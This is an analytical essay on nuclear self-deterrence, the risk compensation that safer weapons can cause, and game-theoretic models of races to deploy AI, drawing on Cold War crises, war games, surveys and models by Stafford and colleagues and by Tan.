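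In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how much more accurate nuclear weapons have become and how far their yields can be reduced. Half the warheads on one early submarine missile would have exploded more than a mile from their targets. American aircraft now carry an accurate bomb whose yield the crew can reduce to a tiny fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

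Supporters of such weapons argue that a president who has only large ones will be "self-deterred." Suppose Russia fired one small nuclear weapon at a NATO air base, and every available nuclear reply would kill hundreds of thousands of people. The president might refuse to order one, and Russia might attack because it expected him to refuse. Most of that reluctance would come from conscience or concern for reputation. Blowback would add to it only if the president feared fallout on allies and American troops, or smoke over American farmland.

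The Trump administration used a version of this argument in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which proposed a low-yield warhead for some submarine missiles that the Navy has since deployed. The administration feared that Moscow saw a gap in the American arsenal and might exploit it by using a small nuclear weapon first, and argued that closing the gap would make nuclear war less likely. Since the United States already had low-yield bombs for aircraft, the case for the new warhead depended on whether Russia doubted that the aircraft could reach their targets.

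The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue more broadly that accurate, low-yield weapons could let the United States destroy an enemy's nuclear forces with few civilian deaths, and that a threat is easier to believe if a president could bear to carry it out. The Carnegie Endowment's *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents* (2020) quotes their judgment that Washington is deliberately seeking "strategic primacy," the ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces. Besides low-yield weapons, that effort includes missile defense, submarine hunting and cyberattacks.

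Critics reply that a president is more likely to use a weapon he can bear to use. Much then depends on whether a small nuclear war would stay small. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Michael Quinlan, a British official who spent decades on nuclear policy, saying that anyone who puts a tidy percentage on the chance of escalation "is talking through his hat." An enemy who believes that his missiles could be destroyed cleanly also has a reason to fire them early. According to Burr, former Soviet generals told interviewers that they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis and so thought they needed the option of striking first.

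Scott Sagan leaves open whether the new weapons strengthen deterrence, lower the threshold for use, or do both. The United States kept small battlefield weapons throughout the Cold War and never used one in war, which is some evidence that such weapons don't lower the threshold much. But those weapons were less accurate, and any war between the superpowers would have put American cities at risk. A clean strike on a country with a few vulnerable missiles, such as North Korea, would be more tempting.

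### How a safer weapon can raise the total risk

People take more risk when a precaution makes each risk smaller, a general pattern economists call risk compensation. In the break-even formula, a precaution can lower p, the chance of ruin, or D, the loss from ruin, and either change makes acting more attractive.

The total chance of ruin is the chance that the actor goes ahead multiplied by p, the chance that doing so ruins it. If a government has a 20 percent chance of attacking during a crisis and p is 10 percent, the total is 2 percent. If engineers then halve p to 5 percent and the chance of an attack triples to 60 percent, the total rises to 3 percent, even though an attack is half as dangerous to the government as before.

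Halving p can raise the total only if the chance of an attack more than doubles. If the government was already more than 50 percent likely to attack, that chance cannot double, so the precaution must reduce the total. Precautions are therefore most likely to backfire when fear is holding the government back.

The government itself may still gain. The leader whose break-even probability is 10 percent holds back at p = 12 percent but attacks at 8 percent, because the attack is then worth 0.2W to him. By his own valuation he is better off, even though his risk of ruin has risen from zero to 8 percent. That added risk harms people who would share the ruin but not the victory.

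Shelters sharpen this division. If they cut the leader's D from 9 to 4 times W, his break-even probability doubles to 20 percent, and he will accept a 15 percent risk that he would once have refused. His own people are better protected, but people in a neutral country downwind are now exposed to that risk with no more protection than before.

Supporters of low-yield warheads answer that the formula describes only one of the two actors in their argument. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 2 percent chance that the enemy uses a small nuclear weapon first and a 0.5 percent chance that the United States does. If a more believable American reply halved the enemy's chance and doubled the American one, the total would fall from 2.5 to 2 percent. If the American chance quadrupled instead of doubling, the total would rise to 3 percent. Nobody has measured how much low-yield warheads change either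 chance.

### Safer technology in a race

The same problem arises when states race to deploy a powerful new technology such as military AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing to be first. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the model combines the security fears of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race.

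Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and its level rises by chance over time. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the top level of knowledge the technology is perfectly safe, so a state that waits may eventually win without risk.

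Each state's payoff falls by 1 if there is a disaster and by e, a number between 0 and 1, if it loses the race. Stafford and colleagues call e the enmity between the states. Because e is less than 1, each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

Suppose two states are tied at the middle level. If both wait for the safe version, each has an even chance of winning and an expected loss of e/2. If one of them deploys the weaker version now, let s be the chance that this settles the race, by victory or by disaster, and d the chance of disaster. Compared with waiting, a victory leaves the state e/2 better off, while a disaster leaves it 1 − e/2 worse off. The net gain is (s − d)e/2 − d(1 − e/2), which simplifies to se/2 − d, so deploying early is better than waiting whenever d is below se/2. With s at 50 percent, a state would accept a risk of disaster of up to 7.5 percent against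 a mild rival (e = 0.3) and up to 15 percent against a bitter one (e = 0.6).

Stafford and colleagues then vary how dangerous it is to deploy the most powerful version available. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The states change their behavior when that danger falls to about 20 percent, and again at about 17 percent. The last column of the table follows from the model's rules and the example's values.

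| Danger of deploying the most powerful version | What the two states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Neither deploys unless they draw level, and then both deploy the weaker version | about 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both deploy the most powerful | about 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | about 17% |
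| 5% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | about 5% |

Safety researchers who cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent would quadruple the chance of disaster. Once both states always deploy the most powerful version, further safety work only reduces the risk, because neither can become less cautious. But even at 5 percent, the lowest value in the example, the race is slightly more dangerous than it was when fear held both states back.

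Safety work backfires in this model only when the states are still avoiding the most dangerous version of the technology. For tied states, Stafford and colleagues prove that it can backfire if the weaker version is moderately effective and carries little risk. Their calculations show the same pattern when one state leads. Safety work is more likely to make bitter rivals safer, because they deploy dangerous technology sooner, while friendlier rivals need a larger improvement before the total risk falls. Even so, more enmity in the model never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

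They assume that a disaster harms both states, but also examine the case in which it harms only the state that deployed the technology, which is closer to pure blowback. The numerical results are similar, although a state no longer has a reason to deploy quickly to stop its rival from causing a disaster.

The state that is behind can also be the more reckless one. If enmity is high and its less advanced technology has a decent chance of working, it cuts corners because it is unlikely to win otherwise. Catching up then makes the race safer, since the state can get the same performance at less risk. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, it stays out until it catches up, and the race becomes more dangerous when it does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more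 often, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Volunteers in a laboratory game do not risk their own countries, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later modeled technology races in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. Military AI may be such a case if its first user can gain a lasting advantage before others catch up.

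Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results with rivals until they can reduce the danger substantially, or should make a weaker version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead. Following this advice requires knowing roughly how dangerous the technology is and how much danger each state will tolerate. The states in the model know the danger exactly, but estimates for advanced AI differ enormously. Withholding a safety method from a rival who was going to deploy anyway would leave everyone less safe.

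The timing of safety progress matters as well as the amount. A developer has a reason to deploy a system now if a method makes it somewhat safer today, but may wait if they expect it to be much safer next year. The economists Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favors restraint.

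## What crises, war games and surveys show

The calculations so far assume that leaders weigh the harm they might do to themselves against what they could win. Crises, war games and surveys show how people reason about nuclear attack, but most of this evidence concerns fear of the enemy. To isolate the effect of blowback on decisions, researchers would need a case in which the enemy could not hit back, or an experiment that varied the expected harm from smoke or fallout while keeping the danger of retaliation the same.

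### A first strike over Berlin

In the summer of 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened to give East Germany control of access to West Berlin. If fighting broke out and NATO lost, President Kennedy's main nuclear option was the SIOP, the all-out war plan whose fallout had worried the Army and Navy. American planners expected the weapons on alert to kill 37 percent of the Soviet population, and the full force to kill 54 percent. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, doubted that a president would order such an attack after losing a battle on the German border. In a top-secret memorandum of 5 September, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he sketched a much smaller first strike.

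Kaysen counted 88 points to bomb: 46 at the home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 at bases where the bombers would stop on the way to America, and 16 at missile sites. Some aircraft could hit two, so the first wave would need 41 bombers, or 55 if a quarter were lost on the way. They would fly in low to avoid detection and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. He thought the raid might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens.

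He also warned that intelligence might have missed some missile sites, bombers might have moved to other bases or be in the air, and submarines might be at sea. Anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet force, which he put at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons, could survive and reach the United States. A few megatons on New York and Chicago could kill between 5 and 13 million Americans, and even a raid that destroyed 99 percent of the Soviet force might leave 10 to 20 megatons.

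All the American deaths in Kaysen's estimates come from Soviet weapons. He wanted American bombs to explode in the air to limit fallout, but his purpose was to spare Soviet civilians and so give Moscow less reason for revenge. The memorandum is therefore good evidence that uncertainty about an enemy's surviving weapons counts against a first strike, but it offers no evidence about blowback from the attacker's own weapons.

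A briefing six weeks earlier may contain a hint of it. On 20 July, military and intelligence leaders told Kennedy about a study of a surprise attack in late 1963. According to notes that The American Prospect (1994) published, he asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters after an attack and was told two weeks. The magazine took him to mean Americans sheltering from fallout that drifted around the world after an American strike on the Soviet Union. But it isn't clear from the notes who would be attacking whom, and Americans would have needed shelters after a Soviet attack too. Kennedy's remark after the briefing, "And we call ourselves the human race," sounds more like moral disgust than fear of fallout harming Americans.

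Kennedy never had to decide about Kaysen's raid. On 20 September General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, advised him that if general war became inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet weapons. Kennedy is recorded as asking how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, defended the existing plan and offered no smaller alternative. Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a settlement the same month. According to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, Kennedy knew of the first-strike proposal but was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons at all.

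### Kennedy's odds over Cuba

In October 1962 American planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and most of Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb them. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney admitted that even hundreds of sorties on the first day could not guarantee destroying every missile, according to notes quoted by the National Security Archive (2024). Kennedy chose a naval quarantine, which he announced the next day.

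Kennedy's advisers had spent five days debating how many missiles were ready to fire, how the NATO allies would react, and what Khrushchev would do. According to The New York Review of Books, an air strike might miss some missiles and lead the Soviets to retaliate from Cuba, or in a place where they had the advantage, such as Berlin. These were all fears of what other governments would do. The United States also had about 2,000 strategic bombers and more than 200 intercontinental missiles, against roughly 135 Soviet long-range bombers and a handful of unreliable missiles, according to figures cited in The American Prospect. Kennedy did not attack despite that lead, which suggests that a small number of surviving enemy weapons was enough to restrain him.

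The best-known number from the Cuban missile crisis is Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war was "between one in three, and even." It comes from his adviser Theodore Sorensen, in a 1986 interview quoted in *Politically unthinkable* (Michaels, 2024). Sorensen thought the probability impossible to quantify. He recalled putting it above even one night and considerably below a third at other times that week.

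Taken literally, the odds do not fit easily with the break-even formula. If doing nothing had been safe, a one-in-three chance of war would have been worth running only if Kennedy thought nuclear war less than twice as bad as removing the missiles was good, which is hard to believe. If he thought it 99 times as bad, he could have accepted those odds only if he believed that leaving the missiles in place carried a nearly 33 percent chance of war.

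Kennedy may have believed something like that, because he expected a Soviet move against Berlin. But the figure more likely describes the whole crisis, including whatever Khrushchev might do, and overstates the risk the quarantine added. Either way, the danger Kennedy accepted was war between two armed states. The figure still appears in arguments about AI, including AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), but it doesn't measure his fear of blowback or his tolerance for it.

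### Danger as a bargaining tool

In July 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling sent President Kennedy a paper on Berlin in which he argued for deliberately running the risk of general war. He wrote that the purpose of using a few nuclear weapons should be to frighten Soviet leaders with that risk rather than to destroy targets. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, noted that the paper made a "deep impression" on the president.

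If nuclear war would destroy both sides, neither can convincingly threaten to start one deliberately. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance." A government can take steps that make war more likely without choosing war, and leave its opponent to decide whether the dispute is worth the growing danger.

Schelling pictured two climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, since both would fall. But one can move closer to the edge, or dance on the loose gravel, until the other gives in. The climber who cares more about the dispute should be willing to accept more risk, and so should win.

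On this view, the quarantine worked because it raised the chance that somebody would fire a shot. The pressure grew when an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, but Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the danger pushed both men toward a compromise.

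The political scientist Robert Powell objected that an accident cannot start a nuclear war by itself, because a leader still has to order the attack. If ordering it would be suicidal, the threat depends on somebody acting irrationally. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, accept that leaders keep this choice but argue that it is itself a source of risk. A humiliated or frightened leader may overreact to an accident, lose self-control, or misread an unauthorized act by the opponent's forces. Neither side can be sure how the other's leader will behave, so each has something to fear.

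Powell's objection is weaker when the danger is blowback. After a collision at sea, somebody still has to order a nuclear attack, but smoke from burning cities would rise without any further decision. Blowback also weakens Matthew Kroenig's argument that a state with a superior arsenal can run greater risks because it could destroy many of its enemy's weapons. Pauly and McDermott compare this to a climber cutting the rope that ties him to a rival before pushing the rival off. If Carl Sagan was right about a first strike, the smoke would ruin the attacker even if it had destroyed the enemy's weapons.

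### Why players in war games held back

Schelling tested some of these ideas on officials. The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) describes a game played from 8 to 11 September, days after Kaysen finished his memorandum, with two teams of about four people each from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House. A second game followed at Camp David at the end of the month. Schelling was the controller and gave the players new events to respond to.

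Schelling, who had explained how to use the risk of war as a tool, found that experienced officials playing his war games mostly reduced that risk, and he could not get a war started. Kaysen, who played, recalled a game that began with an uprising in East Berlin and West German police rushing to help the rebels. Whatever Schelling added, Kaysen said, "we damped it down." Schelling remembered that it was extraordinarily difficult to keep the crisis going. He had also found it hard to write a believable story in which the two alliances reached nuclear war step by step without doing foolish things.

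The political scientist Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button* (2018), studied the declassified records of 26 American war games from 1958 to 1972. After each game the players explained their decisions, and Pauly sorted their stated reasons for not using nuclear weapons into five kinds. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, gives the counts. A game can appear in more than one row of the table.

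| Reason players gave for holding back | Games, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| No military need, or conventional weapons would do better | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

Fear of retaliation was the only reason for restraint in five games, and lack of military need was the only reason in one. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appeared alone, so the records cannot show whether any of them would have restrained the players by itself. Ludvik admires Pauly's work but considers about a quarter of its coding decisions debatable. In one 1972 game, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited action and also doubted that the conflict would stay limited. Pauly counted this only as fear of retaliation.

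None of the five categories covers blowback. A player who worried about fallout on American troops would have been classified under military need or ethics, or not at all. No one playing before 1973 could have worried about nuclear winter, which scientists did not describe until a decade later. The games are useful as evidence about conscience. If officials had absorbed the nuclear taboo, we would expect them to have raised it in more than three games, although people trained to sound hard-headed may leave their moral reasons unspoken.

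War games may not resemble real crises, because the players know nobody will die. However, one Pentagon official who had played Schelling's games remarked during the Cuban crisis that it showed how realistic the games were. The results also depend heavily on who plays, since undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. The same warning applies to recent games between AI language models, because they produce data about language models, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out.

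Michaels asks why planners' scenarios so often include nuclear use when nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. He answers that planners want to know what happens once a government has chosen to use them, so they assume that choice and concentrate on warheads and targets. He adds that when players did use nuclear weapons in games, the designers had often made the story less plausible to suit a client.

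Michaels's main example is the scenario that dominated American debate in the 1970s, in which the Soviet Union destroys America's land-based missiles and then threatens its cities. Critics pointed out that thousands of American warheads on submarines and bombers would survive. Michaels thinks they should also have asked what Moscow wanted. Edward Teller imagined Soviet leaders demanding that the United States keep out of the Eastern Hemisphere, but neither he nor anyone else explained why Washington would agree after losing millions of people. In 1977 the strategist Herman Kahn gave a panel of experts a version in which the Soviets had a good chance of a largely successful strike. The panel decided the Soviets would still not risk it, because they could not be sure how much damage even a disorganized reply would do.

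Carl Sagan built his argument about nuclear winter on the same scenario. If Michaels is right, Soviet leaders were not considering a first strike, so they did not need the blowback to restrain them. He quotes a retired Soviet general who said that the political leadership never discussed one, even during the Cuban crisis. But a Soviet general had reason to say so, and American officials did discuss one. Kaysen wrote that the United States should be prepared to start a general war with its own first strike, and Power recommended one directly to the president. Michaels has better support for his claim that no leader is known to have found the idea attractive.

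### What surveys measure

Unlike historians, survey researchers can give one group information about blowback, withhold it from another, and compare the answers. In January 2023 Paul Ingram of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did this with 3,000 people, half in Britain and half in the United States, and reported the results in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023).

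Half the participants in each country first answered questions about nuclear winter and looked for a minute at two graphics summarizing Xia and colleagues' estimates of famine. Everyone then read two invented news stories. In these, Ukraine fires 40 missiles deep into Russia, and Russia answers with three nuclear weapons, each as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, killing at least 15,000 people in a largely rural part of Ukraine. They then rated several possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

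| Group (750 people each) | Supported a nuclear strike | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, not shown the graphics | 158 | 21% |
| United States, shown the graphics | 131 | 17% |
| Britain, not shown the graphics | 157 | 21% |
| Britain, shown the graphics | 135 | 18% |

Support fell by three or four percentage points, or about a sixth of its original level. Ingram reports that all his results are statistically significant, but neither country's result is significant on a standard two-sided test of these counts. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the American one about 8 percent of the time, and as large as the British one about 15 percent of the time. Pooling the two countries lowers this to about 2 percent, so the graphics probably had a small effect.

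Ingram emphasizes a larger drop among supporters of the governing parties, from 96 to 66 among American Democrats and from 38 to 27 among British Conservatives. Subtracting the Democrats from the American totals shows that support among other Americans rose slightly, from 62 to 65. Either Democrats responded to the graphics and other Americans did not, or the split is partly luck, since researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will usually find a group with a big effect.

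The experiment does not isolate blowback either. Russia could retaliate in the story, and Ingram reminded participants that the more forceful responses risked a wider nuclear war. The graphics covered deaths from the explosions as well as from hunger, and most of the hungry would be in countries that had no part in the war. Someone who turned against a nuclear strike after seeing them might have feared starving or objected to starving others. When Ingram asked people what had influenced them, one option combined the two motives by referring to avoiding "killing civilians in other countries, or triggering global famine." He also tested retaliation, whereas the hardest question about self-deterrence concerns a first strike.

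His figures on awareness may matter more than the effect of the graphics, because voters can hardly press their leaders to consider a danger they have not heard of. Only 3 percent of the British participants and 8 percent of the Americans said they had a good understanding of nuclear winter from recent media. Slightly more remembered the 1980s debate.

World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a campaign group's summary of academic research, describes two American survey experiments from 2018 that tested some of these motives separately. Vivid information about what a nuclear attack does to a city lowered support for a strike, and so did an explicit mention of the risk of retaliation. But the harm in the first experiment fell on the people under attack, so it measured something closer to conscience than to fear for oneself.

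Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino came closer to a clean test of self-deterrence, though they were studying the nuclear taboo. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013) they told Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear attack when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear attack was twice as likely to work. Sagan and Valentino later described a war with Iran in which the president could drop a nuclear bomb on a city to avoid an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About six in ten Americans said they would approve of the bombing, even if it killed two million Iranian civilians.

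In both stories, the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and the attack did not harm the United States. Many Americans were willing to go ahead under those conditions, so a good part of their usual reluctance probably comes from fear of the consequences for themselves. A researcher could use these stories to test blowback directly by telling half the participants that smoke from the attack would ruin American harvests. Fear of retaliation could not explain any difference between the groups, although concern for hungry people abroad could still explain some of it.

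Even a perfect survey of the public would not measure the views of the people who decide. Ludvik cites the caution of Pauly's officials as a reason not to treat public opinion as a guide to what decision-makers think. Unlike survey respondents, a president also has days of briefings and knows that the order is real.

### Leaders who think they are losing

Unlike expected utility theory, prospect theory takes into account whether a leader feels he is winning or losing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published it in 1979, found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, usually what they have or think they should have. Most of their subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but nearly all preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although that gamble was worse on average. People also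 feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

Scholars of war have concluded that a leader who sees himself as losing will run risks he would otherwise refuse. In the earlier brinkmanship example, where war is ten times as bad as losing the dispute, a leader who went by expected value would accept up to a 10 percent risk of war. In prospect theory, his limit depends on what he regards as normal. Giving way is a loss if he thinks the disputed thing is already his, while prevailing is a gain if he has got used to being without it. The table uses the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

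| How the leader sees the dispute | Highest risk of war he accepts | The same, if he also exaggerates small chances |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way would be a loss | 13% | 7% |
| Prevailing would be a gain | 6% | 2% |

The leader who fears a loss accepts more risk in both columns, as the scholars expect. The last column accounts for Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people give small probabilities too much weight. A 7 percent chance of war then feels like 13 percent, so even the leader who fears a loss is more cautious than expected value would make him. Prospect theory therefore predicts recklessness most clearly when disaster is fairly likely. For a small chance of ruin, such as many people attach to nuclear winter, it may predict restraint. The values come from gambles over money, and nobody knows whether they hold for the destruction of a country.

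Some decisions in real crises fit the theory. Rose McDermott argued in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) that President Carter approved the 1980 attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran because he was already losing standing at home and abroad. The mission was very risky, and it failed with the deaths of eight servicemen. Kennedy's decision in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis fits less well. The Soviet missiles had worsened his position, which according to the theory should have made him bolder, yet he chose a quarantine over an air strike. Khrushchev also withdrew the missiles, even though doing so meant a humiliating loss.

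Leaders who were losing have also repeatedly declined to use nuclear weapons. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that the United States eventually lost in Vietnam rather than "win it" with nuclear weapons. Michaels adds that the Soviet Union lost its allies and then collapsed with very little violence, and that by 2024 Russia had suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties in Ukraine without using a nuclear weapon. These cases count against a simple version of the theory only if leaders believed nuclear weapons would recover what they were losing, and Michaels thinks they generally did not.

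The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe a leader's reference point. Scholars usually infer it from speeches and memoirs when they already know what he did, so they can easily conclude that a leader who gambled must have felt he was losing. A leader in a bad position may also gamble simply because he has less left to lose. The cases also provide little evidence about blowback, because Carter's gamble put the rescuers and the hostages at risk, not the United States, and Kennedy and Khrushchev each feared what the other might do.

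## When a rival could cause the same catastrophe

Holding back protects a leader from a catastrophe only if nobody else causes it. Smoke from a nuclear war would cool even countries that had fired no weapons, and an AI system that escaped its makers' control might also do harm outside their country.

By the earlier formula for a dangerous status quo, an attack is worthwhile if its chance of ruin, p, is below (W + qD)/(W + D), where W is the value of victory, D the loss from ruin and q the chance of the same ruin if the leader holds back. If the rival is certain to take the same gamble at the same odds, q equals p and the condition becomes p < 1. The leader should then attack unless ruin is certain, however large D is, because the chance of ruin is the same either way and D cancels out.

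### How the cost of catastrophe drops out

David Tan, a finance scholar at Macquarie University in Australia, derived the result for AI. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects to outperform people at all cognitive work. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system stays under control and yields a prize worth V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise catastrophe costs each state D. Their expected payoffs are:

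Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state hurries to deploy as soon as leading is worth more than following. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV > I, which means that deployment starts when the prize reaches

V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of keeping control is 80 percent, the follower gets none of the prize and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. Deployment starts at a prize of 12.5, but the leader's expected value is positive only above 262.5, where 80 percent of the prize exceeds the investment of 10 plus the expected catastrophe loss of 200. Tan calls the range between these two prizes the "suicide region". At a prize of 100, for example, leading is worth −130 and following −200, so each state would rather lead, although both would have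 0 if neither deployed.

| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Prize at which deployment starts | Prize above which it has positive expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 |

A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region, but it doesn't make anyone deploy sooner. The starting point stays at 12.5 while the prize needed to justify the risk rises, so more of the deployments are not worth the risk. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan wrote that mutually assured destruction then becomes "merely a baseline condition" of the race.

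*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, where he thinks the size of the disaster does deter. A state that waits in his nuclear example keeps the peace, which is worth about 0. If π now stands for the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, striking pays only when πV − (1 − π)D − I is above 0, or when

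V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With the same numbers, the threshold is 262.5, and it rises with D. Tan has enemy retaliation in mind, but the algebra would be the same if D were the harm from smoke drifting back over the attacker's farms.

Tan's two cases differ only in what happens to the side that waits. The nuclear state gets peace, while the AI developer gets its rival's AI, with all its risks. A government convinced that enemy missiles were about to launch would be in much the same position as Tan's AI developer. If the developer's rival were also willing to wait, the developer would be in the nuclear state's position. Tan's conclusion therefore depends on his premise that the rival will deploy regardless.

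### Whether the rival will act regardless

Tan defends the premise by limiting his model to the end of the race. He argues that both sides are already racing, so each should assume it can't change the other's decision to accelerate.

An essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes two writers who give reasons for thinking so, then argues against both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being left behind permanently, so each side would be tempted to break any treaty. Hunter Ash argued that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same action. A state that discovered a secret rival project too late would have nothing to retaliate with.

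These are reasons to think that the rival will probably deploy, but cancellation requires that it certainly will. Let k be the chance that the rival deploys if this state holds back. Waiting then has an expected cost of k(1 − π)D, and with no prize for the follower, deployment starts at

V = (I + (1 − k)(1 − π)D)/π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Starting prize if catastrophe costs 1,000 | Starting prize if catastrophe costs 10,000 |
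|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| 50% | 137.5 | 1,262.5 |
| 0% | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |

If there is even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back, the size of the catastrophe, D, affects the decision again. The worse the catastrophe, the more that small chance matters, which reverses Tan's conclusion that D has no effect.

The rival's timing matters too. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly, following π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent and λ the speed of learning. If the chance of control is 80 percent today, doubling the research time would raise it to 96 percent. A rival that is certain to deploy, but only after that extra research, would therefore run a 4 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 20 percent. The average loss from waiting would then be 40, and a state should deploy now only for a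 prize above 212.5. The risk cancels completely only if the rival is about to deploy at once.

As evidence, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up their AI work in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of disaster. But they would also have done so if their leaders thought disaster unlikely or the prize large enough to justify the risk. Some of the people in the race have said that their choice depends on what others do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such remarks are easy to make, but they are at odds with the idea that every developer will go ahead whatever its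 rivals do.

Tan describes a case in which the premise fails. If reliable inspection showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the rival and wait until deployment had a positive expected value. But he expects this calm to end as both sides get close to deploying, because a state that sees its opponent about to succeed may hurriedly deploy an unsafe system of its own. Inspection could therefore stabilize the early race and later provoke a rush to deploy.

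For that reason Tan wants to change the payoffs. A state could share the prize or post collateral that it would forfeit if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. In the example, the follower would need a guaranteed 49 percent of the prize to delay deployment until the two states together could expect to gain from it, at a prize of 512.5. Collateral of 2,000 would have the same effect. That is twice one state's loss in a catastrophe, because the catastrophe hits both. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global disaster, but he thinks smaller sums would still help.

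He is less hopeful about voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs. But a pause that the other side believed in would lower k, and in the table above a lower k has a large effect even when the prize, the investment and the harm from a catastrophe stay the same.

### When the race becomes a trust game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses a simple model to show when the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In the model, each side gets 0 if neither builds superintelligence. The winner of a race gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner loses control, which happens with probability p and costs both sides D. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss balance.

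| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| This side builds | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

When the rival builds, the expected loss from ruin, pD, appears in both cells of the right-hand column and cancels, so building is better by (1 − p)W no matter how bad ruin would be. But when the rival holds back, only building risks ruin, and building is better only if p is below W/(W + D), the same break-even probability as for a leader with no rival.

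The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of ruin is below the break-even probability. Above that, it becomes a trust game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather act than be the only one to hold back. Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%." He would be right if ruin were only as bad as victory is good, but the break-even probability falls as ruin gets worse.

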